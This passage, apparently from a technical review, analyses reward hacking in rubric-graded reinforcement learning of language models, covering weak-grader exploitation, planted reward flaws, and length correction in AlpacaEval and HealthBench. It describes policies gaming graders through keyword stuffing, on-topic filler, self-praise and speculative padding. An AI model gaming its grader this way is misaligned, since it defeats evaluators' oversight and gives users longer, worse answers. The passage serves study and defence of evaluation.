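Among the top-scoring answers to the easier prompt, honest ones outnumber false ones five to one, so the error rate levels off at one in six. False answers outnumber honest ones two to one among the top scores on the harder prompt, and more sampling mostly finds more false answers. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) had already pointed out that extra sampling cannot separate false passes from true ones when the verifier is imperfect.

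Rao, Yu and colleagues (*Mining or Synthesis?*, 2026) found the same pattern in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed to produce both a passing and a failing solution, and human experts rechecked a sample of the passing ones. The experts rejected 28% of these solutions when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. The better of two language-model judges found about half as many false passes as the experts.

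Training repeats this selection thousands of times, each time starting from the policy that the last round produced. If honest and false answers get the same score, selection alone doesn't change the ratio between them. False answers take over where honest answers rarely succeed, or where false answers score higher. They also have an advantage that the formula leaves out, because a stock phrase that fools the grader could earn points on thousands of prompts, while a fact about warfarin earns them on only a few.

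### A weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, tested this with rubric rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 12,519 medical prompts and separately on 19,806 science prompts. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which agrees much more often with stronger models. The four runs otherwise used the same settings, including 16 answers per prompt, and the grader judged all the criteria for an answer in one call.

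Every 25 training steps, the policy answered 300 held-out prompts. The training grader and a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers against the same rubrics. The panel never supplied reward, so any gap between the two scores comes from how the graders apply the rubric.

Their main measure is the exploitation rate. For prompt $i$ and criterion $k$ with weight $w_{ik}$, let $N_{ik}$ be 1 if the training grader credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and let $J_{ik}$ be 1 if all three panel models reject it. Then

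$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}\,J_{ik}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}}$$

This is the share of newly credited weight that the whole panel rejects.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% rising to 65% | 63% rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The 65% is a share of only the credits the policy gained since the previous checkpoint, not of all its credits. GPT-4o-mini's 10.3% rate of false credit before training is a share of all verdicts, including the many "not met" ones, so the two figures aren't comparable. As a share of credits alone, the earlier rate is much higher. It would be roughly 31% if the panel credits about 29% of criteria in the untrained model's answers, as it did by weight on another set of medical prompts. By that estimate, the starting value of 39% is not much worse than the grader's ordinary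 performance.

The rate can rise because false credits become more frequent or because true ones run out, and the second clearly contributed. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450, while the weak grader's score kept rising. Some verdicts also change by chance between checkpoints, and the measure counts every change from unmet to met as a new credit. The divergence between the two scores is therefore stronger evidence of exploitation than the exact percentages.

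Larger policies had the same problem. The medical runs with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies under GPT-4o-mini again began near 39% and climbed by about 25 points. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), another study led from Scale AI, also found that a stronger judge's score peaked and then fell while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising, in runs with Qwen3 policies.

The damage was milder on HealthBench. On 1,000 of its conversations, with GPT-4.1 as grader, the score of the policy trained under the weak grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. It lost about a fifth of its gain, although the paper's text gives the figure as a quarter. The policy trained under the strong grader ended at 0.316. The weak grader's policy still finished well above where it started, and most of the harm was wasted training after step 200.

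The training score was no help in deciding when to stop, since in every run it was highest at or near the final checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't require a panel. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, collect its answers, and measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. In training with the weak grader, this gap stopped shrinking at about the point where the panel's score peaked.

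The panel's members are also models. When tested against about 3,200 human verdicts per field, they scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to passes and fails. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training grader, scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The panel was therefore no better than the strong grader on this measure, and their close agreement may partly reflect shared mistakes. The human verdicts also covered only answers from older GPT-4 models, and nobody checked the panel against people on answers from a policy trained against a grader.

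### How the graders went wrong

Across the four runs, the researchers collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader newly credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the grader's and the panel's explanations and wrote one sentence on why the grader had failed. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into classes. The percentages below are shares of those cases. The two smallest were calculated from the totals for each group. The warfarin examples are invented.

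| Class | Share | Example of false credit |
|---|---|---|
| Missing conjunct | 32.9% | The criterion asks for a weaker drug and a higher risk of clots; the answer mentions only the weaker drug |
| Topical alignment | 21.1% | "Diet matters when you take warfarin" earns the points for explaining the risk of clots |
| Inferred content | 17.9% | "Keep your intake steady" earns the points for stating that vitamin K counteracts warfarin |
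| Missing supporting element | 16.6% | The criterion asks for advice and the reason for it; the answer gives only the advice |
| Concept substitution | about 8% | Telling the clinician about new medicines counts as telling them about a change of diet |
| Incomplete enumeration | about 3% | The criterion asks for three foods; the answer names two |

Keyword stuffing exploits topical alignment, an error in which the grader accepts an answer that is on the right subject but doesn't make the required claim. In a missing-conjunct error, the grader gives credit to an answer that meets only part of the criterion. That credit is also wrong, but an answer can earn it with useful content and no padding.

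The mix of errors hardly changed during training and was almost the same for both graders, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that such errors are a general weakness of checking rubrics with language models. That may be right, but a model also sorted the errors into classes, and the same panel defined the errors throughout. If the panel is too strict about compound criteria, for example, missing conjuncts would look common under any grader.

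### When the grader is right and the answer is worse

A better grader solved only part of the problem. The researchers compared answers from the final medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader against the untrained model's answers on 500 prompts. A panel of three judge models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% without it.

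Both percentages are consistent with a denominator of all 500 prompts (429 and 392 of them). Removing the prompts where either set of judges had a tie leaves 432. On 304 of these (70.4%), the judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while the judges without it preferred the untrained model.

The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
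|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Medical answers grew even more under the weak grader, to about four times their original length. Their overall rating fell by 2.26 points, compared with 0.95 under the strong grader. In science, the rating fell by 1.65 points under the weak grader and 0.31 under the strong one. The decline was less than half as large under the strong grader in both fields, but the judges still preferred the untrained model's answers.

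Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the rubrics, which put 90.2% of their weight on presence-based criteria. In the next table, the first column of figures gives the share of all rubric weight that each kind of criterion carries, and the other two give the share of that kind's weight that the panel credited.

| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
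| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| A mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoiding something specific | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Freedom from errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, followed by topic mentions. Both are easy to add. A policy can attach "consult your doctor" to every medical answer, and a grader that credits it is applying the rubric correctly.

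When each rise is multiplied by its weight, specific facts account for about 6.2 of the 13.5 points by which the total score rose, and disclaimers for about 2.9. The trained model included more of the facts that the rubrics required, but it used far more text to do so. Credit for presence-based criteria rose by about half, from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the answers became 2.8 times as long.

### How strong the case against the rubrics is

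The researchers support their explanation with correlations across 500 prompts and eight checkpoints. To remove differences in difficulty between prompts, they subtracted each prompt's average from its values. Credit for presence-based criteria then correlated with length at +0.525, while credit for absence-based criteria correlated at −0.005, which is indistinguishable from zero.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because length and presence-based credit both rose during training. Any two quantities that rise together will correlate across checkpoints, whether or not one affects the other. Absence-based credit stayed nearly flat, so it had little trend in common with length. Subtracting each checkpoint's average as well would show whether answers that grew more than average also gained more credit than average.

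The figures for factual claims have the same limitation. On a subset of 200 prompts, presence-based credit correlated with the number of incorrect claims (+0.204) but not with the share of claims that were incorrect (−0.008). Longer answers evidently contained more errors because they made more claims, with no sign that individual claims became less reliable as credit rose.

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations don't establish a cause. To test for one, someone would have to train on the same prompts with more weight on absence-based criteria and see whether the answers stayed shorter and better. The study also has only one training run per configuration, because of the cost, so its confidence intervals account for the choice of evaluation prompts but not for variation between training runs. All four runs moved in the same direction, so the decline is unlikely to be pure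 chance, but the differences between graders are less certain.

No person judged overall quality either, and the instructions to the rubric-free judges favored short answers. They defined conciseness as the absence of padding and required the judges to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Many doctors would agree with that standard, but the 78.4% reflects it as well as the judges' own preferences. A patient who wanted a thorough answer might choose differently. The fall of almost three points in conciseness is still hard to dismiss.

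HealthBench shows the same pattern in a weaker form. Answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, presence-based credit rose from 40.6% to 49.3%, and absence-based credit stayed at about 71%. The overall rating without a rubric fell by only 0.24. On 237 of the 718 prompts without ties (33.0%, less than half the earlier rate), judges preferred the trained model when they had the rubric and the untrained model when they did not.

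Penalties might explain the smaller decline on HealthBench, because absence-based criteria hold 22.5% of the weight in its rubrics and only 8.6% in the others. The policy never received rewards from HealthBench's rubrics, so their penalties can't have restrained it and can only have made the rubric score agree better with the judges' overall preferences. The smaller decline could also have nothing to do with the rubrics, since the questions differ and the answers grew less.

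### Planting a flaw on purpose

A grader has many weaknesses, so ordinary training runs can't show which one produced which habit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore deliberately added one to the reward, which was a normal rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found a chosen feature in the answer. One version of the bonus rewarded specific words and another explicit self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on an instruction-following dataset, and tracked the rubric score without the bonus.

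Six of the eight combinations of dataset and bonus led to exploitation, including both with a bonus for words and both with a bonus for self-praise. The total reward kept rising while the score excluding the bonus leveled off or fell. On HealthBench, training without a bonus raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus for words it reached 44.4, and with the bonus for self-praise it fell to 36.1. Only the bonus differed between these runs, so they are much better evidence of cause than a correlation would be.

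The experiment doesn't show that a small, naturally occurring flaw in a grader would have the same effect. The bonus was large, and the policy got it every time the feature appeared, whereas a real grader usually errs on some criteria and not others. Bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 gave similar results in the runs the researchers repeated, but even 0.3 is more than most single criteria are worth.

The timing of each exploit can help in choosing probes. Exploitation of the favored words began around step 91 on HealthBench and step 116 on the other dataset, while self-praise began around steps 460 and 478. Wang, Hao and colleagues link this difference to how often each feature appeared in good answers early in training. The favored words were about as common in good answers as in poor ones, so ordinary learning did not suppress them, whereas self-praise was more common in poor answers. With only six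 runs, this explanation is plausible but not established. If it holds, on-topic filler and rubric vocabulary should be among the first tricks to spread, because good answers contain similar text.

### What a test before training would have caught

Mahmoud and colleagues did not run a padding or keyword test, so their error classes are the best guide to what one would have shown. A line that uses the right vocabulary but makes no claim tests directly for topical alignment, which accounts for 21.1% of the false credits. On-topic filler might also have detected some of the inferred-content errors, which account for another 17.9%. Even a thorough test would therefore have covered at most 39% of the false credits.

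The other three-fifths mostly involve answers that meet part of a criterion or offer something close to it. Padding with no relevant content can't reveal those errors, but adding text that meets only half of a compound criterion could. For the warfarin rubric, the tester would add "a sudden rise in vitamin K weakens the drug", say nothing about clots, and check that the grader still doesn't award the 3 points.

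Agreement with the panel on ordinary answers was enough to choose between the two graders, without a probe. In medicine, that agreement was 83% for GPT-4o-mini and 92% for GPT-OSS-120B, and GPT-4o-mini was the one that caused more trouble in training. A padding test would also have helped show which kinds of text the policy might learn to write.

A test that checks only for inflated scores would probably have missed the decline under the strong grader. GPT-OSS-120B might have passed by giving the padded and stuffed answers no points, yet the policy could still have earned points legitimately by adding disclaimers, lists and facts, however long the answer became. A tester could have noticed the danger by also checking for a missing penalty. Adding up the weights of the criteria that penalize anything would have revealed the same danger without calling a grader.

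Probes written before training can't include every phrase a policy will later come up with. Wang and colleagues found claims of rubric compliance, which became more common as reinforcement learning went on. Testers therefore need to repeat the probes during training, using answers from the current policy and adding any new habits they find in its highest-scoring answers.

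## Correcting scores for length

An evaluator who can't stop a grader from favoring long answers can still correct the scores afterwards. For pairwise judges, the usual method is length control, which uses regression to estimate what the win rate would be if the compared answers were equally long. For rubric graders, the usual method is length adjustment, which subtracts a fixed amount for every character above a reference length. Both methods change only the final number, not the individual verdicts.

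### A regression for win rates

Length control began with AlpacaEval, whose judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. For each instruction, the judge gives a probability that the model's answer is the better one, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a logistic regression that predicts the probability from the model, the difference in length and the instruction:

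$$q = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{\sigma}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and turns 0 into 0.5. The model term $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the general advantage of model $m$ over the baseline $b$. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ describes how difficult instruction $x$ is, while $\psi_m$ and $\psi_b$ describe how much that difficulty affects each model.

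The length term contains the two answers' lengths, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of their difference over all instructions. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how much a longer answer helps in this comparison. Because the tanh function flattens, extra length has diminishing returns. An answer that is one standard deviation longer gains $0.76\phi$, and one two standard deviations longer gains only $0.96\phi$.

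After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over the $N$ instructions:

$$W_{\text{LC}} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_x \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The result estimates how often the judge would prefer the model if its answers were as long as the baseline's and otherwise just as good. Nobody observes such answers, so the estimate depends on the regression being roughly right.

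In an invented benchmark with two instructions, the model term is −0.4 and the length coefficient is 1.2. The model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's on one instruction and two standard deviations longer on the other.

| | Instruction 1 | Instruction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model term | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Instruction term | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Length term | +0.91 | +1.16 |
| Predicted probability of winning | 0.73 | 0.56 |
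| The same, with the length term at zero | 0.52 | 0.29 |

The model's win rate is 65% before length control and 41% after it, so it goes from beating the baseline to losing to it.

The corrected figure still behaves like a win rate. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the model and the baseline turns 41% into 59%. Dubois and colleagues fit the coefficients for each model separately and reuse the instruction difficulties, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the existing scores.

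The formula could let uniform padding keep much of its benefit, because it estimates the effect of length from instructions on which the model's answers are longer or shorter than usual. Suppose a model adds the same 1,500 characters of filler to every answer, and the differences in length otherwise vary by only about 300 characters. Every difference is then about five standard deviations, so the tanh is close to 1 for every instruction and the length term is nearly constant. The regression can't separate a constant bonus for length from a constant advantage in quality, and the mild penalty that Dubois and colleagues add on large values of $\phi$ shifts the credit towards the model term. Their tests used prompts that ask for more or less detail, which change some answers more than others.

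### How far the win rates moved

Dubois and colleagues asked six models to answer with as much detail as possible, asked them to be as concise as possible while giving all the necessary information, or gave them no instruction about length. The table shows how the win rate, in percent, differed between the concise and detailed answers.

| Model | Concise to detailed, before length control | Concise to detailed, after length control |
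|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 to 64.3 | 41.9 to 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 to 24.6 | 23.0 to 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 to 23.2 | 21.6 to 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 to 24.4 | 18.2 to 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 to 12.8 | 15.8 to 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 to 2.9 | 4.5 to 6.8 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the instruction about length moved the win rate by 41.4 points before length control and by 9.7 after it. For Mixtral, the effect almost disappeared. Length control helped much less with the other models. The effect shrank only from 15.2 to 12.1 points for Claude 2.1, and it grew slightly for GPT-3.5, from 5.4 to 6.2.

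Part of the reason is arithmetic. These models write shorter answers than the baseline, so length control raises their win rates towards the middle of the scale, where the same change in quality moves the win rate by more points. Concise answers may also deserve to lose more often, because a model told to be brief can leave out something useful. Some of the remaining range could therefore reflect a real difference in quality.

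Correcting for length changed the leaderboard considerably. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose 20 places. Snorkel's preference-tuned version of Mistral, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell eight. Dubois and colleagues note that this fits the suspicion that developers of open models had exploited AlpacaEval's preference for length.

The test of the new order was its agreement with Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. Over 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. With so few models, this is moderate evidence of an improvement (a bootstrap p-value of 0.07). Voters may also favor longer answers, which would make agreement with them an imperfect test of whether the length bias is gone.

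AlpacaEval's published results cover models from 2023 and 2024, and it now matters mainly as the origin of the method. Later evaluators have adapted the method to other kinds of score. For example, the clinical benchmark discussed below cites it as a precedent for adjusting rubric scores.

### Comparing answers of similar length

A simpler idea is to compare only answers of similar length. Hu and colleagues, who explained length bias by the amount of information in an answer, proposed a version called AdapAlpaca. It has reference answers in several length ranges, and the judge compares each answer with a reference from the same range.

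Matching handles uniform padding better than the regression does, because the judge compares a padded answer with a reference of similar length that has real content throughout. It also requires no assumption about the shape of the length effect. But someone has to produce good references in every length range, and the win rate depends on how well the reference model writes at each length. Matching also can't show whether a long answer's extra length was justified, since the judge never compares it with a short one.

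Dubois and colleagues tested two other simple corrections. Length balancing calculates one win rate for instructions where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and another for those where it is shorter, then averages the two. Length normalization divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length. The second column of figures below gives the relative spread of win rates across the three prompts, and the last column gives the number of points gained by a deliberate attack.

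| Method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Spread across prompts | Gain from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length control | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length normalization | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length balancing | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

In the attack, the researchers cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Balancing fails badly because the few good answers that are longer than the baseline's count for half of the average, no matter how many truncated answers are in the other half. The regression can also be misled, because the model loses whenever its answers are short and the regression attributes those losses to length. The uncorrected win rate under the attack was 3.7%, while the length-controlled win rate was 25.9% without the penalty on $\phi$ and 12.2% with it.

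### A charge per character

A rubric score has no second answer to compare lengths with, so the correction needs a fixed reference point. OpenAI introduced one for HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks from clinicians' conversations with a chat assistant. With $s$ as the rubric score on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\ell$ as the length of the final answer in characters, the adjusted score is

$$s_{\text{adj}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000), \qquad c = 0.0000294$$

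Every 500 characters cost 1.47 points on a 100-point scale. An answer of 4,000 characters that earns 60 points keeps 54.1.

Sources differ on how the formula treats answers shorter than 2,000 characters. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe a penalty for each character beyond 2,000, which would leave the scores of shorter answers unchanged. The developers of KMed-31B, a medical model from the Korean company NAVER, apply the formula as written above, so an answer of 1,000 characters gains 2.9 points. The next table shows such a gain in their results.

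Under the two-way version, an empty answer that incurs no penalties would score 5.9 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional. It would score 15.7 on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations from the original benchmark, because the coefficient there is larger, at 0.0000784 per character. A one-way correction avoids giving points to empty answers, but it does not reward a model for writing fewer than 2,000 characters when 800 would do.

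In the two-way version, the adjustment is linear in length, so the average adjusted score depends only on the average rubric score and the average length. Readers can therefore work out the average length of the answers from the average scores before and after adjustment.

### A ranking that reverses

KMed-31B shows how much the choice of score can matter. NAVER trained it from Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight Google model, partly with rubric rewards. The table gives scores on HealthBench Hard without extended reasoning. The lengths can be calculated from the difference between the two scores.

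| Model | Rubric score | Adjusted score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.87 | 25.25 | about 4,120 characters |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.59 | 41.21 | about 1,670 characters |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.29 | 31.97 | about 2,810 characters |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 22.95 | 18.50 | about 2,570 characters |

KMed-31B ranks first on the rubric score but third after adjustment for length, 16 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Its gain over the model it was trained from shrinks from 18.9 points to 6.8.

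The reversal between KMed-31B and GPT-5.6 Sol does not depend on the exact coefficient. KMed-31B leads by 3.28 points before adjustment and uses about 2,450 more characters per answer, so any penalty above 0.0000134 per character puts GPT-5.6 Sol ahead. That threshold is less than half the smaller coefficient for HealthBench Professional. The order of KMed-31B and Claude Opus 5 is more sensitive to the coefficient, because it changes at about 0.0000272, just below that smaller value.

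On HealthBench Professional, adjusting scores for length reverses the order of the top two models. Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 67.94 to 62.36 before the adjustment and trails it by 57.76 to 59.08 afterward. KMed-31B is third in both rankings.

All these scores come from NAVER's own runs, with GPT-5-mini as the grader. OpenAI used GPT-4.1 to grade HealthBench and GPT-5.4 to grade the professional version, so NAVER's scores aren't comparable with those in a laboratory's reports. Published scores can also change for reasons unrelated to length. In September 2026, OpenAI revised its HealthBench scores for GPT-6 Astra to correct a misconfiguration in the earlier evaluations.

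The adjustment also reverses the choice between two ways of computing the rubric reward, which NAVER compared when training a version of the model that uses extended reasoning. In one, the grader judged each criterion separately and the reward was the weighted total. In the other, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single rating. These were the scores on HealthBench Hard after 200 steps:

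| Reward | Rubric score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Total of separate criteria | 56.19 | 3.82 |
| Single rating | 50.50 | 31.94 |

Training on separate criteria scores nearly 6 points higher before the adjustment for length and 28 points lower after it. The answers it produced had grown to about twice the length of the others. Their scores before and after adjustment imply an average length of roughly 8,700 characters, for which the deduction is 52 points.

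A penalty that large is hard to interpret. On HealthBench Hard, an answer that meets every criterion and breaks no rule would score zero at about 14,800 characters. Few readers want an answer that long from a chat assistant, but they would probably still value it more than a reply that earned no points. A slope that describes the difference between 1,500 and 3,000 characters may not hold at 9,000.

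### Where the slope comes from

The coefficient $c$ is meant to reflect how much a score rises with length. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* that HealthBench Professional estimated this relation "across conditions of verbosity". They followed the same approach for their own benchmark, Med Evidence Bench, and describe each step.

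The open-ended questions are in Chinese. There are 852 standardized scenarios, which state the clinical question, and 365 based on real laboratory reports, in which the model has to find the problem itself. A response's score is the share of the rubric's points that it meets, or zero if it makes any of the listed safety-critical errors.

The researchers drew a random third of the questions of each kind and had two models answer them under three prompts: for a concise but complete interpretation, for simply an interpretation, and for a detailed interpretation. Median length rose from about 506 to 1,905 characters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 824 to 2,519 for Qwen3.8-Max. The researchers then fitted a straight line through the three pairs of average length and average score for each model and kind of question.

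| Model | Kind of question | Points per 1,000 characters | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Standardized | 7.9 | 5.6 to 10.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Standardized | 4.2 | 2.4 to 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Laboratory report | 5.2 | 3.3 to 7.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Laboratory report | 5.7 | 3.3 to 8.3 |

The average is 0.0000575 per character, or 5.75 points per 1,000 characters. This is between OpenAI's two coefficients, but the comparison means little because these responses are in Chinese.

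Zhao and colleagues applied this slope to all ten systems and all the open-ended questions, including the third on which they had estimated it. They used the median response length for each kind of question as the reference length, which was 1,151 characters for standardized scenarios and 1,730 for laboratory reports. Responses shorter than the reference gain points, as in NAVER's version, but no response's score can fall below zero.

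Adjusting for length changed little here. The ranking on laboratory reports stayed the same, with OpenEvidence, a medical search system, still first even though its score fell from 0.447 to 0.424. On standardized scenarios, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from 0.453 to 0.407 and lost second place to Kimi-K3, which rose from 0.442 to 0.456. Those two were so close before the adjustment that applying about a fifth of the estimated slope would have reversed their order.

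The contrast with KMed-31B is probably due more to the models than to the method. Length adjustment reorders a ranking when the leaders differ greatly in length but only slightly in rubric score, as they do on HealthBench Hard. Evaluators could report the slope of the length penalty at which two models swap ranks, as calculated above. Readers who disagree about the right penalty could then see which comparisons depend on it.

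### What the charge should measure

The most serious objection to either correction is that long answers may deserve their higher scores. If the grader correctly finds three more facts in the longer answer, a length penalty takes away credit that the answer earned.

The verbosity prompts can't rule this out. A model asked for a detailed answer adds content as well as words, and Zhao and colleagues say that their slope reflects both. The slope therefore overstates the grader's error unless all the extra credit was undeserved. The earlier finding that people also preferred detailed answers to concise ones suggests that much of the credit was deserved.

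Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose of the correction. If it is meant to remove grading errors, the slope should come from padding that people have checked and confirmed adds no content. The dose test described earlier supplies such a slope. A grader that ignores filler would have a slope of zero and need no adjustment, even if its scores rose steeply with detailed prompts.

If the length penalty is meant to represent the reader's time, its size shouldn't depend on the grader's behavior. The penalty per 500 characters should equal the points of content a reader would give up for an answer that much shorter, which an evaluator could estimate by asking doctors or patients to choose between answers. This penalty can be justified even when every verdict is correct. It would address the problem Mahmoud and colleagues found with their strong grader, where the policy legitimately met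 more criteria but judges without the rubric thought its answers were worse.

A third purpose, which fits the verbosity prompts best, is to remove the effect of instructions about length. Any developer can tell a model to write more, and if that alone raises the score by several points, a leaderboard partly ranks those instructions. Correcting scores with a slope estimated from the instructions cancels their average effect, whether or not the extra credit was deserved. Dubois and colleagues argue similarly that a benchmark shouldn't depend too much on the prompting strategy, since users usually think of a benchmark as a comparison of models.

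This is a reasonable goal, but it disadvantages models that are better at writing thorough answers. Suppose two models both write 2,000 characters by default, and one can use another 1,000 to add six relevant facts while the other can only repeat itself. Applying the same penalty per character to both is fair only if the six facts earn the first model more points than the penalty deducts. On HealthBench Professional, the penalty for the extra 1,000 characters is just 2.9 points.

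### One slope for every task

The same length penalty can also be too large for one question and too small for another. OpenAI's coefficient for HealthBench Hard is 2.7 times that for HealthBench Professional, although both benchmarks contain medical conversations. In Zhao and colleagues' results, DeepSeek's slope on standardized scenarios was nearly twice Qwen's, so the right penalty is uncertain for the eight systems they didn't measure.

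The variation within a benchmark may be just as large. Cruz and Rey-Blanco break down the 525 tasks in HealthBench Professional into 142 writing tasks, 147 research questions and 236 consultations. A discharge letter can properly take 4,000 characters, while the answer to a question about a dose may need 200, yet both have the same reference length. An 1,800-character answer to the dose question would receive a small bonus under the two-way formula.

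AlpacaEval's regression is more flexible in that it estimates a separate length coefficient for each model. But that coefficient is the same for every instruction, so it doesn't distinguish a letter from a short factual question either.

Using a separate reference length for each kind of task, as Zhao and colleagues do, would help with the first problem. Separate slopes are harder to estimate. With 122 questions and three prompts, the intervals for the slopes already run from about 3 to 8 points per 1,000 characters, and dividing the questions further would widen them. A single slope may therefore be better for a small benchmark, provided that the evaluator also reports the unadjusted rubric score.

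### Writing to the charge

Once developers know the length penalty, they can tune a system to it. Cruz and Rey-Blanco openly describe their company, TietAI, doing this with MDIA, a medical system in which several Gemini-based components research a question, route it to a specialist prompt, write the answer and check it. One late version added a target of 2,000 to 3,000 characters, instructed the writing component to cut verbosity but never content, and had the checking component trim anything longer. The average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and the score on HealthBench Professional, with GPT-5.4 as grader, rose from 0.6166 to 0.6272.

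Cruz and Rey-Blanco attribute the rise to a smaller length penalty, which implies that both scores include it. If so, the shorter answers must have lost rubric points. Cutting 1,594 characters reduces the penalty by 4.7 points under OpenAI's formula, but the score rose by only 1.1. By that calculation, the rubric score before adjustment fell by about 3.6 points, from 68.7 to 65.0. Evidently, either the shorter answers omitted some content that earned rubric points, despite the instruction to keep everything important, or the grader no longer detected it.

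That tradeoff might still be worthwhile, since readers may prefer an answer that is a third shorter and slightly less complete, and the length penalty is meant to encourage such answers. But the benefit is uncertain. Each score has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so a rise of 1.1 is hard to distinguish from chance. Grades from a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, don't resolve this because the paper reports them inconsistently. In a footnote, the score rises from 0.6585 to 0.6771, but in the table of versions it falls from 0.6771 to 0.6585.

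Cruz and Rey-Blanco also chose the target length from their results on the benchmark itself. Across its 525 tasks, answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68, those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71, and those below 2,000 averaged only 0.47. They then reported the new score on the same tasks, so the target may suit these rubrics better than it suits other questions from clinicians.

A penalty per character also fails to deter many speculative additions. Suppose a rubric has 30 positive points and a criterion is worth 5 of them. Meeting it adds 16.7 points to the score out of 100, while a sentence of 100 characters subtracts 0.29. Adding the sentence therefore raises the adjusted score on average if it has more than a 1.8% chance of earning the criterion. With the larger coefficient for HealthBench Hard, the threshold is still only 4.7%. A system optimized for the adjusted score would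 drop pure filler but keep disclaimers, lists of remote possibilities and anything else with a small chance of meeting a criterion.

### Keyword stuffing costs almost nothing

For the same reason, length adjustment does little to stop answers from gaining points by copying words from the criteria. The stuffed sentence in the warfarin example is only 90 characters long. If it gained the 50 points possible under HealthBench's rule, the adjustment would subtract about a quarter of a point.

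Keyword stuffing doesn't have to make an answer longer. A model can replace a useful sentence that no criterion asks for with an equally long line of rubric terms, and the length adjustment stays the same. Length control has the same limitation. If two answers are equally long and a judge prefers one for its vocabulary, the length term is zero and the regression counts the preference as an advantage of the model that wrote it.

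Matching by length can't detect the exchange either. A tester can detect it by reusing the earlier control with terms from another question's rubric, but replacing a sentence instead of adding one so that the length stays the same.

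## Repairing the grader and the rubric

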